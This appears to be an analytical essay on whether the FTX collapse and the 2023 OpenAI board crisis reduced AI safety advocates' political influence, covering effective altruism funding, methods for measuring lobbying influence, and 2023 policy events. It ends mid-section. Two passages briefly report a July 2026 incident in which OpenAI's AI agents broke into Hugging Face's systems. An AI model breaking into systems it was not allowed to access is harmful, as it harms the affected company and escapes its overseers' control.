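# Whether reputational damage reduced the political influence of AI safety

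## The scandals and the two claims about their political cost

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI, above all mass-casualty misuse (such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon) and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some advocates want companies to report to the government on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and want a public body with the money and staff to test them. In 2023 several pressed Congress to require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI. Others want the whole field to slow down. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, reports that 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government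 for a slowdown.

Much of AI safety's early funding and many of its early staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Two scandals, in November 2022 and November 2023, ruined EA's reputation among many people. People still disagree about whether AI safety lost political influence as a result, and both sides can cite real events.

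### How a charity movement came to fund AI safety

EA first focused on global poverty. An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces its root argument to the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer reasoned that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which compares charities by their measured results. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. A typical EA donation bought mosquito nets, which are cheap and save lives at a rate people can estimate.

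The argument that took EA from nets to AI starts from the premise that people not yet born matter as much as people now alive. There could be trillions of them, so on this view an event that wiped out humanity would be far worse than any present-day harm, and even a small cut in the chance of such an event would do more good than most other uses of money. This view, longtermism, moved from the edge of EA to its centre around 2022, as MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* described at the time. Longtermists put AI and engineered pandemics near the top of their list of concerns. A neighbouring movement, rationalism, also encouraged concern about AI. It grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. Many EA adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic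 and Google DeepMind, which Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes to a belief that AI could do both great good and great harm.

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna pay for, and which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. By 2022 it had put $260 million into risks from advanced AI. In the autumn of 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* followed the money into the capital:

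- $55 million and then $42 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University;
- $15.5 million in two months of 2023 to the RAND Corporation, for work on AI and on biosecurity;
- nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies;
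- $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public letter in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI;
- $30 million, back in 2017, to OpenAI itself.

Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a flat with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

The recipients deny that the money influenced their conclusions. RAND and CSET both told Politico that funders have no say over their findings, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organization does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for years received much more of EA's money than AI has. Still, anyone in Washington who wanted to connect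 an AI safety expert to EA could usually do so easily.

### Oregon, and the fall of FTX

Some people were suspicious of EA money before the scandals. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's 6th congressional district. A political action committee (PAC) set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent $11 million to support him. Flynn campaigned on economic growth and pandemic preparedness. He had voted in two of the previous 30 elections, and most local Democrats didn't know him. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and another thought he was a Russian bot. He lost the primary to Andrea Salinas.

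MIT Technology Review published this account while Bankman-Fried was still among the richest people in crypto, so hindsight about the fraud cannot have influenced it. But according to the account, Oregonians were put off by outside money, heavy television advertising and a candidate few of them had met. The episode is better evidence that voters resent rich outsiders than that they had a view on effective altruism.

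Bankman-Fried was then the movement's best-known member. He practised "earning to give", the EA idea that a talented person may do the most good by getting rich and donating the money. He said he had founded FTX to give away 99% of what it made him. His FTX Future Fund, which listed artificial intelligence among its focus areas, had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022. He had also invested early in Anthropic.

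FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Customers' deposits had secretly gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, the court found that customers lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence on 12 June 2026. In the court's opinion, quoted in Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*, Judge Barrington Parker listed political donations among the things Bankman-Fried had bought with customers' money.

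Nobody disputes that he was, or at least claimed to be, an effective altruist, but people disagree about what follows from that. In the week of the collapse, The New Republic's *Effective Altruism Is Bunk, Crypto Is Bad for the Planet* treated the affair as a reason to rethink the philosophy. A year later, Fortune (2023) interpreted the high-minded talk as a cover for robbery, which would make EA more a disguise for the crime than a cause of it. Within the movement, a blogger writing as Matt argued in a post reprinted on the Effective Altruism Forum that ordinary members could not have prevented the fraud. A reader replied that EA's leaders had either known of warning signs and kept quiet or failed to notice them, and that members might feel betrayed either way.

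### The OpenAI board

The second scandal was much closer to AI policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was unusual in being controlled by a non-profit board, which was responsible for ensuring that the company's AI benefited humanity. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Within days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

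Sources disagree about how many of OpenAI's six board members had ties to EA, and so about how much of this was EA's doing. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three with deep ties to the movement. The case is solid for two of them. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of EA's central institutions. The case is weaker for the third, Adam D'Angelo, whom Semafor included because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar worries about AI. Fortune counted "at least two". OpenAI had told a journalist that September that none of its directors were effective altruists.

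The board's motive is even less clear. Reporters at the time described a coup in the name of AI safety, but the board's public statement gave no safety reason. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Politico in *Altman's OpenAI ouster leaves D.C. asking* that policymakers might take catastrophic risk more seriously if real safety concerns came out, but would not if the directors had simply miscalculated. Either way, he expected both parties to scrutinise EA more. People with EA ties had just tried and failed to remove the man who had been Congress's favourite guide to AI since his Senate testimony in May. The one senator who gave Politico a comment that week, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, praised Altman.

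### The damage claim

The damage claim is that the scandals left AI safety advocates with less political influence than they would otherwise have had. Its strongest version starts from the field's dependence on effective altruism (EA). If one movement supplies much of a field's money, staff and ideas, distrust of the movement spreads to everyone it has funded, and an opponent of a bill can name its backers instead of answering the arguments for it. EA stigma here means the loss of trust that a person, group or bill suffers because of a link to EA. The timing made things worse. White (2023) observed in *Effective obfuscation* that people outside Silicon Valley first heard of EA as Bankman-Fried rose and fell, so many of them learned of the movement through the fraud.

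Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a major donor to AI safety, came close to conceding the point within days of Altman's dismissal. He told Semafor that the crisis had exposed the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance, and noted that traders on a prediction market now rated the affair as bad for AI risk. This was a candid admission from an interested party, but a market forecast made mid-crisis is weak evidence about anything later. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who later became President Trump's AI adviser, went further, predicting on the *All-In* podcast that the OpenAI debacle would finish the EA movement.

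Matt writes that after FTX, people who had gladly called themselves effective altruists began to describe themselves as "EA adjacent" or deny any real connection, and some argued openly that the brand had become toxic. They evidently feared that the association would hurt them. Matt thinks this fear was mistaken, because outsiders barely know that EA exists and hardly remember FTX, and that the clumsy denials did more harm than the association. Some of his readers doubted that fear was the main motive. One suggested that Anthropic staff keep their distance because they disagree with much of EA about whether to build such powerful AI at all.

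### The growth claim

The growth claim is that the political influence of AI safety kept rising after the scandals. The first and loudest people to make it were critics of that influence. Eleven months after FTX collapsed, Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on for AI legislation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained to Politico that the network was planting people across Washington and crowding out attention to the harms AI already causes. A later Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described EA adherents as "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI.

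By the autumn of 2026 supporters were saying much the same. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that EA had grown large enough to influence the world and that people were noticing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long written a newsletter on AI risk, described lawmakers rushing to catch up. He relayed an account from Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and used to struggle for attention in Congress. Soares had gone to Washington to see one representative, and about six came through the room asking how much time was left. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sacks now talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations. He had expected the movement to die, but now describes it as a threat to American competitiveness.

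Claims about the network's size should be discounted somewhat, because critics who warn of a takeover and leaders who want donors and recruits both have a reason to make it look big. Leicht, who wants more and better political spending on AI safety, counted only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington in the mid-2026 essay *The Flood*. Mowshowitz credits the rush of interest to recent events, chiefly a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Neither event has anything to do with EA's reputation recovering. The two claims are also compatible, since influence can rise and still be lower than it would have been without the scandals.

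### Main policy events, 2022 to late 2026

- **4 October 2022:** The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- **September 2023:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley propose licences for companies working on advanced AI.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
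- **21–22 May 2024:** South Korea and Britain host a second summit, in Seoul.
- **1 August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's frontier-model safety bill.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the United States and Britain decline to sign its declaration.
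- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **Mid-2026:** Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte present a draft of the Great American AI Act.
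- **23 July 2026:** Representative Ted Lieu introduces the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte an amended FRONTIER Act.
- **14 September 2026:** Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, as his officials begin attacking EA by name.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary AI accord.

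## How to measure influence and isolate the effect of reputation

People who argue about AI safety's political influence often mean different things by the word. One person counts meetings on Capitol Hill and another counts laws, so they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the advocates are winning. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008), a research note on lobbying in Brussels, usefully defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its own preferences. Under this definition, advocates had influence only if the result would have been different without them, and neither attending meetings nor liking the result is enough to show that.

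### Choosing what to measure

At least five outcomes could count as influence here:

- access, meaning meetings, appointments, testimony slots and a hearing for drafts;
- agenda-setting, meaning that officials take up a problem they would otherwise have ignored;
- preference attainment, meaning how close a policy outcome comes to what a group asked for;
- enacted rules, meaning the laws, orders and regulations actually in force;
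- capacity, meaning the money and staff a field can put to work.

Measures of influence can move in opposite directions. Access was high in the autumn of 2023, when Horizon fellows were working for the senators who mattered most on AI, but Congress did not pass the licensing scheme that advocates wanted. California's SB 1047 reached the governor's desk in September 2024, which was a success at agenda-setting, but he vetoed it. Carrick Flynn's Oregon campaign had plenty of money but lost. In September 2026, Trump's officials were attacking effective altruism by name, and he signed an AI accord with six technology companies that same month.

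An analyst should therefore pick the outcome before looking at the record. Afterwards it is too easy to pick whichever one fits.

### Three ways to measure a lobby's influence

Dür reviews three methods, and each has a typical bias.

Process tracing examines a single decision, using documents, press reports and interviews to establish what a group wanted, what it did to get it, whom it reached, how those people responded, and how much of what it wanted ended up in the decision. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists. Cowles showed that the group had access to key decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that its activity coincided with the relaunch of European integration in the mid-1980s. She argued from this that the group had helped bring about the Single European Act.

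In rough outline, the damage claim requires that an official hears about FTX or the OpenAI board, learns that a particular group has ties to EA, and trusts the group less as a result. The official then does something differently, such as declining a meeting, dropping a witness or deleting a clause, and the resulting policy is further from what the group wanted. Each step should leave some trace, but some leave very little, such as a decision not to invite someone. Dür warns that researchers who apply process tracing strictly can treat a lack of proof of influence as proof that there was none. The method therefore tends to underestimate influence, and it will tend to underestimate lost influence for the same reason.

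Interviews fill some of the gaps, though lobbyists like to claim they had an impact and officials like to say they decided independently. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging influence. Dür describes a case study in which an oil companies' forum stopped the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills that the forum had vehemently opposed. The case study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had only affected "technical questions".

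The attributed influence method is much simpler. It uses surveys, which can ask groups to rate their own influence or each other's, or ask expert observers to rate it. Respondents are likely to consider every channel of influence, including less visible ones. But the answers measure perceptions, and respondents may have reasons to distort them. A group may exaggerate its influence to please its members, play it down to avoid provoking opponents, or exaggerate a rival's to stir up a backlash. Dür reports that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence on European trade policy.

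Much of the evidence for the growth claim so far, from critics and EA leaders alike, is of this kind. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) gives a reason to be careful with it. The book used *Fortune* magazine's Power 25, a list of Washington's most powerful lobbies compiled from a survey of legislators, staff and lobbyists, to test whether a side with more of those lobbies was more likely to get its way. The correlation with success was close to zero, at −0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four. A reputation for power didn't predict who won, partly because the listed lobbies often fought each other.

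Surveys that ask officials to rate groups' influence can also mislead when the question is about reputation. Officials who have come to distrust EA may rate its allies as weak for that reason, whether or not the allies have lost influence. Researchers could then mistake the officials' distrust for evidence that the distrust reduced the allies' influence.

Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted, without examining the process that led to it. In one version, which Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied to EU legislation, the researcher measures how far a government's first and final positions were from the group's ideal, and subtracts the second distance from the first. For example, if a group wants a rule of strictness 10 and a draft moves from 3 to 5, the distance falls from 7 to 5 and the group scores 2. This method can detect influence that nobody saw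 being used, and a researcher can apply it to many decisions at once.

Scoring groups by how close the outcome is to what they wanted also gives them credit for outcomes they may not have caused. AI safety groups wanted the Senate to strike the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but so did state officials who wanted to keep their own laws. The score can understate influence too. A group that spends all its effort stopping something worse may get a low score because the outcome still moved away from its ideal. A group may also lose on four issues out of five but win on the only one it cares about. Groups with extreme positions score poorly even when they moved the outcome a long way, so an organisation calling for a worldwide halt to AI development will almost always appear to have no influence.

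Dür concludes that process tracing is likely to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so combining them may correct both errors. He offers no rule for cases where they disagree. In this dispute, it probably makes sense to use preference attainment to establish what advocates got and process tracing to check why they got it. Statements about who is powerful should count for much less than either.

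### Why most proposals fail anyway

Before blaming a failed bill on reputation, we need to know how often bills fail. The best numbers come from Baumgartner and colleagues. Between 1999 and 2002, they randomly selected Washington lobbyists, giving more weight to the most active organisations, and asked them to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. They followed the resulting 98 issues, from trade with China to payment rates for social workers, for about four years.

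| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Defenders of existing policy usually won. Far more proposals compete for officials' attention than they can take up, and defenders can always argue that the results of change are uncertain, as a Cato Institute review of the book notes. Money helped less than most people assume. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that resources explain under 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, partly because rich groups tend to face other rich groups.

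The president's position mattered much more. In the statistical model, groups seeking change had a 24% chance of getting at least some of it within two years if the administration was not defending the status quo, and 6% if it was. Groups defending the status quo had an 88% chance of keeping it, or 29% if the administration was pushing for change.

Advocates of licences or compulsory testing want new rules, so their bills should fail more often than not whatever EA's reputation, and nearly always under a hostile president. A federal bill that died in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of stigma. By the same reasoning, some victories are weaker evidence of influence. Advocates who fought the moratorium in 2025 were defending existing state powers, which is normally easier than changing policy. How much credit they deserve depends on how hard the White House was pushing. These base rates come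 from federal issues a quarter of a century ago, most of them in Congress, and state legislatures may well behave differently.

When policy changes, it tends to change a lot. The political scientist John Kingdon called the moments when this happens policy windows. In his account, a window opens when officials are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. Crises and elections open windows, which close quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX's collapse damaged the main movement funding AI safety, and ChatGPT made politicians care about AI, so any comparison of AI safety's influence before and after that month includes the effects of both.

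### Rising influence can still be lower than it would have been

The effect of the scandals is a difference between what happened and what would have happened without them:

effect = observed influence − counterfactual influence

Suppose the political influence of AI safety could be scored from 0 to 100, and that it rose from 20 in October 2022 to 50 in October 2026 but would have reached 60 without FTX and the OpenAI crisis. Influence then grew by 30 points, even though the scandals left it 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been. If it would have reached only 50 without the scandals, it still grew by 30 points, but the scandals did not reduce it. Influence could also have fallen to 15 because a hostile government took office. If it would have fallen to 15 without the scandals too, they caused none of the decline.

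Growth in AI safety's political influence doesn't show whether the scandals reduced that influence or made no difference. An analyst has to estimate how much influence AI safety would have had without the scandals, using cases where the stigma of effective altruism (EA) was weak or absent and other conditions were similar, such as comparable bills with different backers, or other countries.

The scandals also did damage that wasn't reputational. FTX's collapse destroyed the fortune behind the FTX Future Fund, which weakened projects that lost their grants even if nobody thought less of them. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board and the formal power that came with them. Both losses are part of the scandals' total effect, but neither is EA stigma, so an estimate of reputational damage has to exclude them.

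### Testing a single causal claim

Process tracing needs some way of deciding how much a piece of evidence is worth. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests that build on work by Stephen Van Evera in 1997. Two of them do most of the work here. A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention, although passing does not prove it. A smoking-gun test works the other way round: passing strongly confirms the explanation, while failing only weakens it a little. (The remaining two are the straw in the wind, which merely nudges, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Single pieces of evidence in politics almost never manage that.)

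Collier illustrates these tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies and somebody drugs his stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night. The main suspect is an outsider, so he fails a hoop test and is ruled out. The curry is also smoking-gun evidence that the plot began inside the household.

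The hoop test for a refused meeting is whether the official knew about the group's EA ties. If the official had never heard of EA, stigma did not directly cause the refusal. But a colleague who did know may have advised against the meeting without giving a reason, so the official's ignorance counts against stigma without ruling it out. Collier likewise notes that how strict a test is depends on what the researcher assumes. Smoking-gun evidence would be a private message, written at the time, in which the official gives the EA link as the reason for refusing. Most refusals will have no such message even if stigma played a part, so its absence proves little.

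Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds that an explanation is right by how much likelier the evidence is under that explanation than under its rival. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, insist that the rival be specific. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only alternative culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

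In an invented case, a congressional official turns down a meeting with an AI safety group and later tells a reporter that the group's ties to effective altruism (EA) were the reason. The stigma explanation is that the official would have agreed to meet if the group had no such ties. The policy explanation is that the official opposes regulation and would have refused anyway. The numbers that follow are also made up.

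- Before the statement, stigma has a 30% chance of being the right explanation and policy 70%.
- If stigma is right, there is a 40% chance that the official says so. Many would plead a full diary.
- If policy is right, there is a 10% chance that the official blames EA all the same, because it makes a convenient excuse.

posterior odds = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.40 ÷ 0.10) = 12 to 7

The probability of stigma rises from 30% to about 63%. Had the official said nothing, it would have fallen to about 22%.

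The answer depends heavily on the 10% chance assumed for a convenient excuse. By late 2026, a loyal official might attack EA on any pretext, so the chance may be higher. If it is 30%, the same statement raises the probability that stigma drove the decision only to about 36%. A private email from 2023 is stronger evidence because its writer had no audience to please. If such an email is 20 times more likely when stigma drove the decision than when policy did, it raises the probability to about 90%. Repeated statements add less evidence than they seem to. If five officials use the same line in the same week, the last four may just be copying the first.

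Rival explanations need not exclude each other, as Collier accepts in the 2019 addendum to his article. Fairfield and Charman suggest rewriting overlapping causes as a graded set, such as "mostly stigma", "both about equally" and "mostly policy". They also doubt that the named tests are needed, since evidence always supports a claim to some degree, and they caution that the probabilities in qualitative work are partly arbitrary. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, replies in effect that analysts make these judgements anyway, and that Bayesian reasoning at least makes them visible. The 63% above has very little value as a finding, but the exercise helps two people who disagree about the refusal see that they are arguing about how often officials use EA as an excuse.

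### What each claim predicts

Showing that reputational damage caused a general loss of influence takes more than a single refusal. It requires several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

| Evidence | If the damage claim is true | If the growth claim is true | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Losses, or a slowdown in gains, begin soon after November 2022 or November 2023 | Access and adopted measures keep rising past both dates | ChatGPT's release; the change of president in January 2025 |
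| Direct traces | Officials or staff privately give EA ties as a reason to refuse or withdraw | Officials seek advocates out and use their drafts | EA as an excuse for a decision made on other grounds |
| Similar bills | Bills with well-known EA backers do worse than similar bills without them | Later bills enact more of what advocates want | Later bills may simply ask for less |
| Countries | Setbacks are worse where politicians know and dislike EA | Gains appear in several countries | Elections, trade and American pressure |
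| Funding | Donors avoid political work, or hide it, for fear of the association | Money and staff for advocacy increase | The loss of Bankman-Fried's own fortune |
| Opinion | Support for a proposal drops when people learn of its EA backing | Support for regulation rises and politicians respond to it | AI incidents that worry people regardless of EA |

In several rows, both claims could be true. For example, advocates may raise more money each year while some donors stay away, and the public may want regulation without having any opinion of EA. The rows on direct traces and similar bills come closest to isolating the effect of reputation, because they compare decisions that differ mainly in whether anyone had EA in mind.

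### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to infer cause from sequence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 ten months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the dismissal contributed to the veto only if someone acted differently on the bill because of it. The choice of end date can also mislead. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower frontier-AI law, exactly one year after the veto, so an assessment of California's advocates would have looked very different in 2025 than in 2024.

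Press attacks should also be distinguished from lost influence, since opponents have little reason to attack a group that nobody listens to. An attack may still do harm, for example by leading a sponsor to withdraw or a staffer to stop replying, and a study should count those effects rather than the attack itself. Famous episodes need similar caution. Baumgartner and colleagues chose their issues at random because the stories that journalists find captivating are not typical.

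People on either side can also account for outside causes selectively. Someone who doubts the damage claim may attribute every loss of 2025 to Trump's election and industry money, but credit the successes of 2023 to the advocates' skill, even though ChatGPT had just drawn worldwide attention to AI. Someone who believes the claim may blame every failure on FTX and dismiss every success as luck. An analysis that accounts for a change of president when explaining a defeat must also account for a sympathetic president when explaining a victory, and for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face when explaining the rush of interest in Congress that followed it.

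## Policy gains in the year after the FTX collapse

In 2023, governments on both sides of the Atlantic adopted measures that AI safety advocates wanted, and people from the field helped write or run several of them. This suggests that the FTX fraud did not badly hurt AI safety's standing with governments, since some of the damage should have appeared that year.

### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter. Prominent figures in EA founded the institute, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, and a foundation financed by Musk pays for part of its work. No leading company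 paused. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but no government did.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement asked for no particular policy, so nobody can score it for preference attainment, but it did affect the agenda. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the pause letter, and UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) quoted the extinction statement. These articles show that journalists connected the letter and the statement to the taskforce, but they don't show that ministers did.

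### Britain's taskforce, Bletchley and the two institutes

The taskforce in those stories began as an effort to build Britain's capability in foundation models faster, rather than as a safety project. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced £100 million for the taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money as an addition to £900 million for computing power. In an EA Forum post, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) judged that the main motive was economic growth. Ministers brought in Matt Clifford, chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to advise on setting up the taskforce, according to New Electronics' *UK government announces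 £100m investment in AI foundation models*.

By June the emphasis had shifted to safety. Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that spring for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* now put safety research first among the taskforce's tasks. The budget was still £100 million, so AI safety advocates can't claim credit for the money, but they can reasonably claim to have influenced how Britain used it. Between the two announcements, the extinction statement was published and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Either event could have influenced him, but the only evidence is the timing. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that by autumn EA-affiliated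 researchers largely dominated British work on regulating advanced AI.

Sunak also convened the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, with Clifford as one of his two representatives in the preparations. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people intended it or not. This was a large agenda-setting success for advocates who had spent years trying to get officials to take such harm seriously, although the declaration placed no binding duty on any company or government.

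The summit's more lasting result was two public bodies to test frontier models. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart, which the Commerce Department set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Advocates got close to what they had asked for, at least in Britain. The American institute had far fewer resources. Fortune (2026) reports that a congressional spending bill included up to $10 million to establish it, and that NIST had too few staff in important technical areas and many substandard buildings.

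### Executive Order 14110 and RAND

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

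Six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation scientist and well-known effective altruist, had asked a Senate subcommittee for six measures. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) describes them specifically enough to compare them with the order.

| Alstott's request | What section 4 contained |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Reporting, plus a plan for cloud companies to identify foreign customers |
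| Compulsory security for models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers report their security measures, at the same threshold |
| Independent safety assessments before, during and after training, with unsafe models held back | Developers report red-team results; nobody can hold a model back |
| A safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Customer checks by sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines | A framework to encourage checks; federal research funders make compliance by suppliers a condition of funding |
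| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Screening under the same framework, with no length specified |

Section 4 of the order took up five of RAND's six recommendations but weakened all five. It gave the government information about frontier training but no power to stop it. Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore overstated RAND's success when he later wrote, in a hostile letter to RAND, that the order captured all six. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants and sat on Anthropic's board, had favoured licences for frontier models, independent audits, clearer liability for developers and a means of shutting down large clusters quickly in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Section 4 included none of these measures.

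RAND took part in drafting the order, although people disagree about how much. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Schreckinger's Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon, discusses Bordelon's finding that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both come to RAND from the Biden White House. Cruz's letter cites Politico's reporting that Alstott and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, and that a RAND spokesperson called the contribution initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later said, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had no role and that its researchers gave technical help when policymakers asked.

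The White House set its threshold at 10²⁶, the same figure Alstott had proposed in his testimony. He had described it as several times larger than any AI system yet made, so he was proposing a threshold for future models. But RAND may already have been sending drafts when he testified, in which case his list partly described work in progress. The match is strong evidence that RAND had access, but weaker evidence that the order would have looked very different without RAND, because a White House that wanted a reporting rule would have needed some threshold and could have found another adviser to suggest one.

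In October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy gave RAND a further $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to the grant page for *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

### Fellows and witnesses

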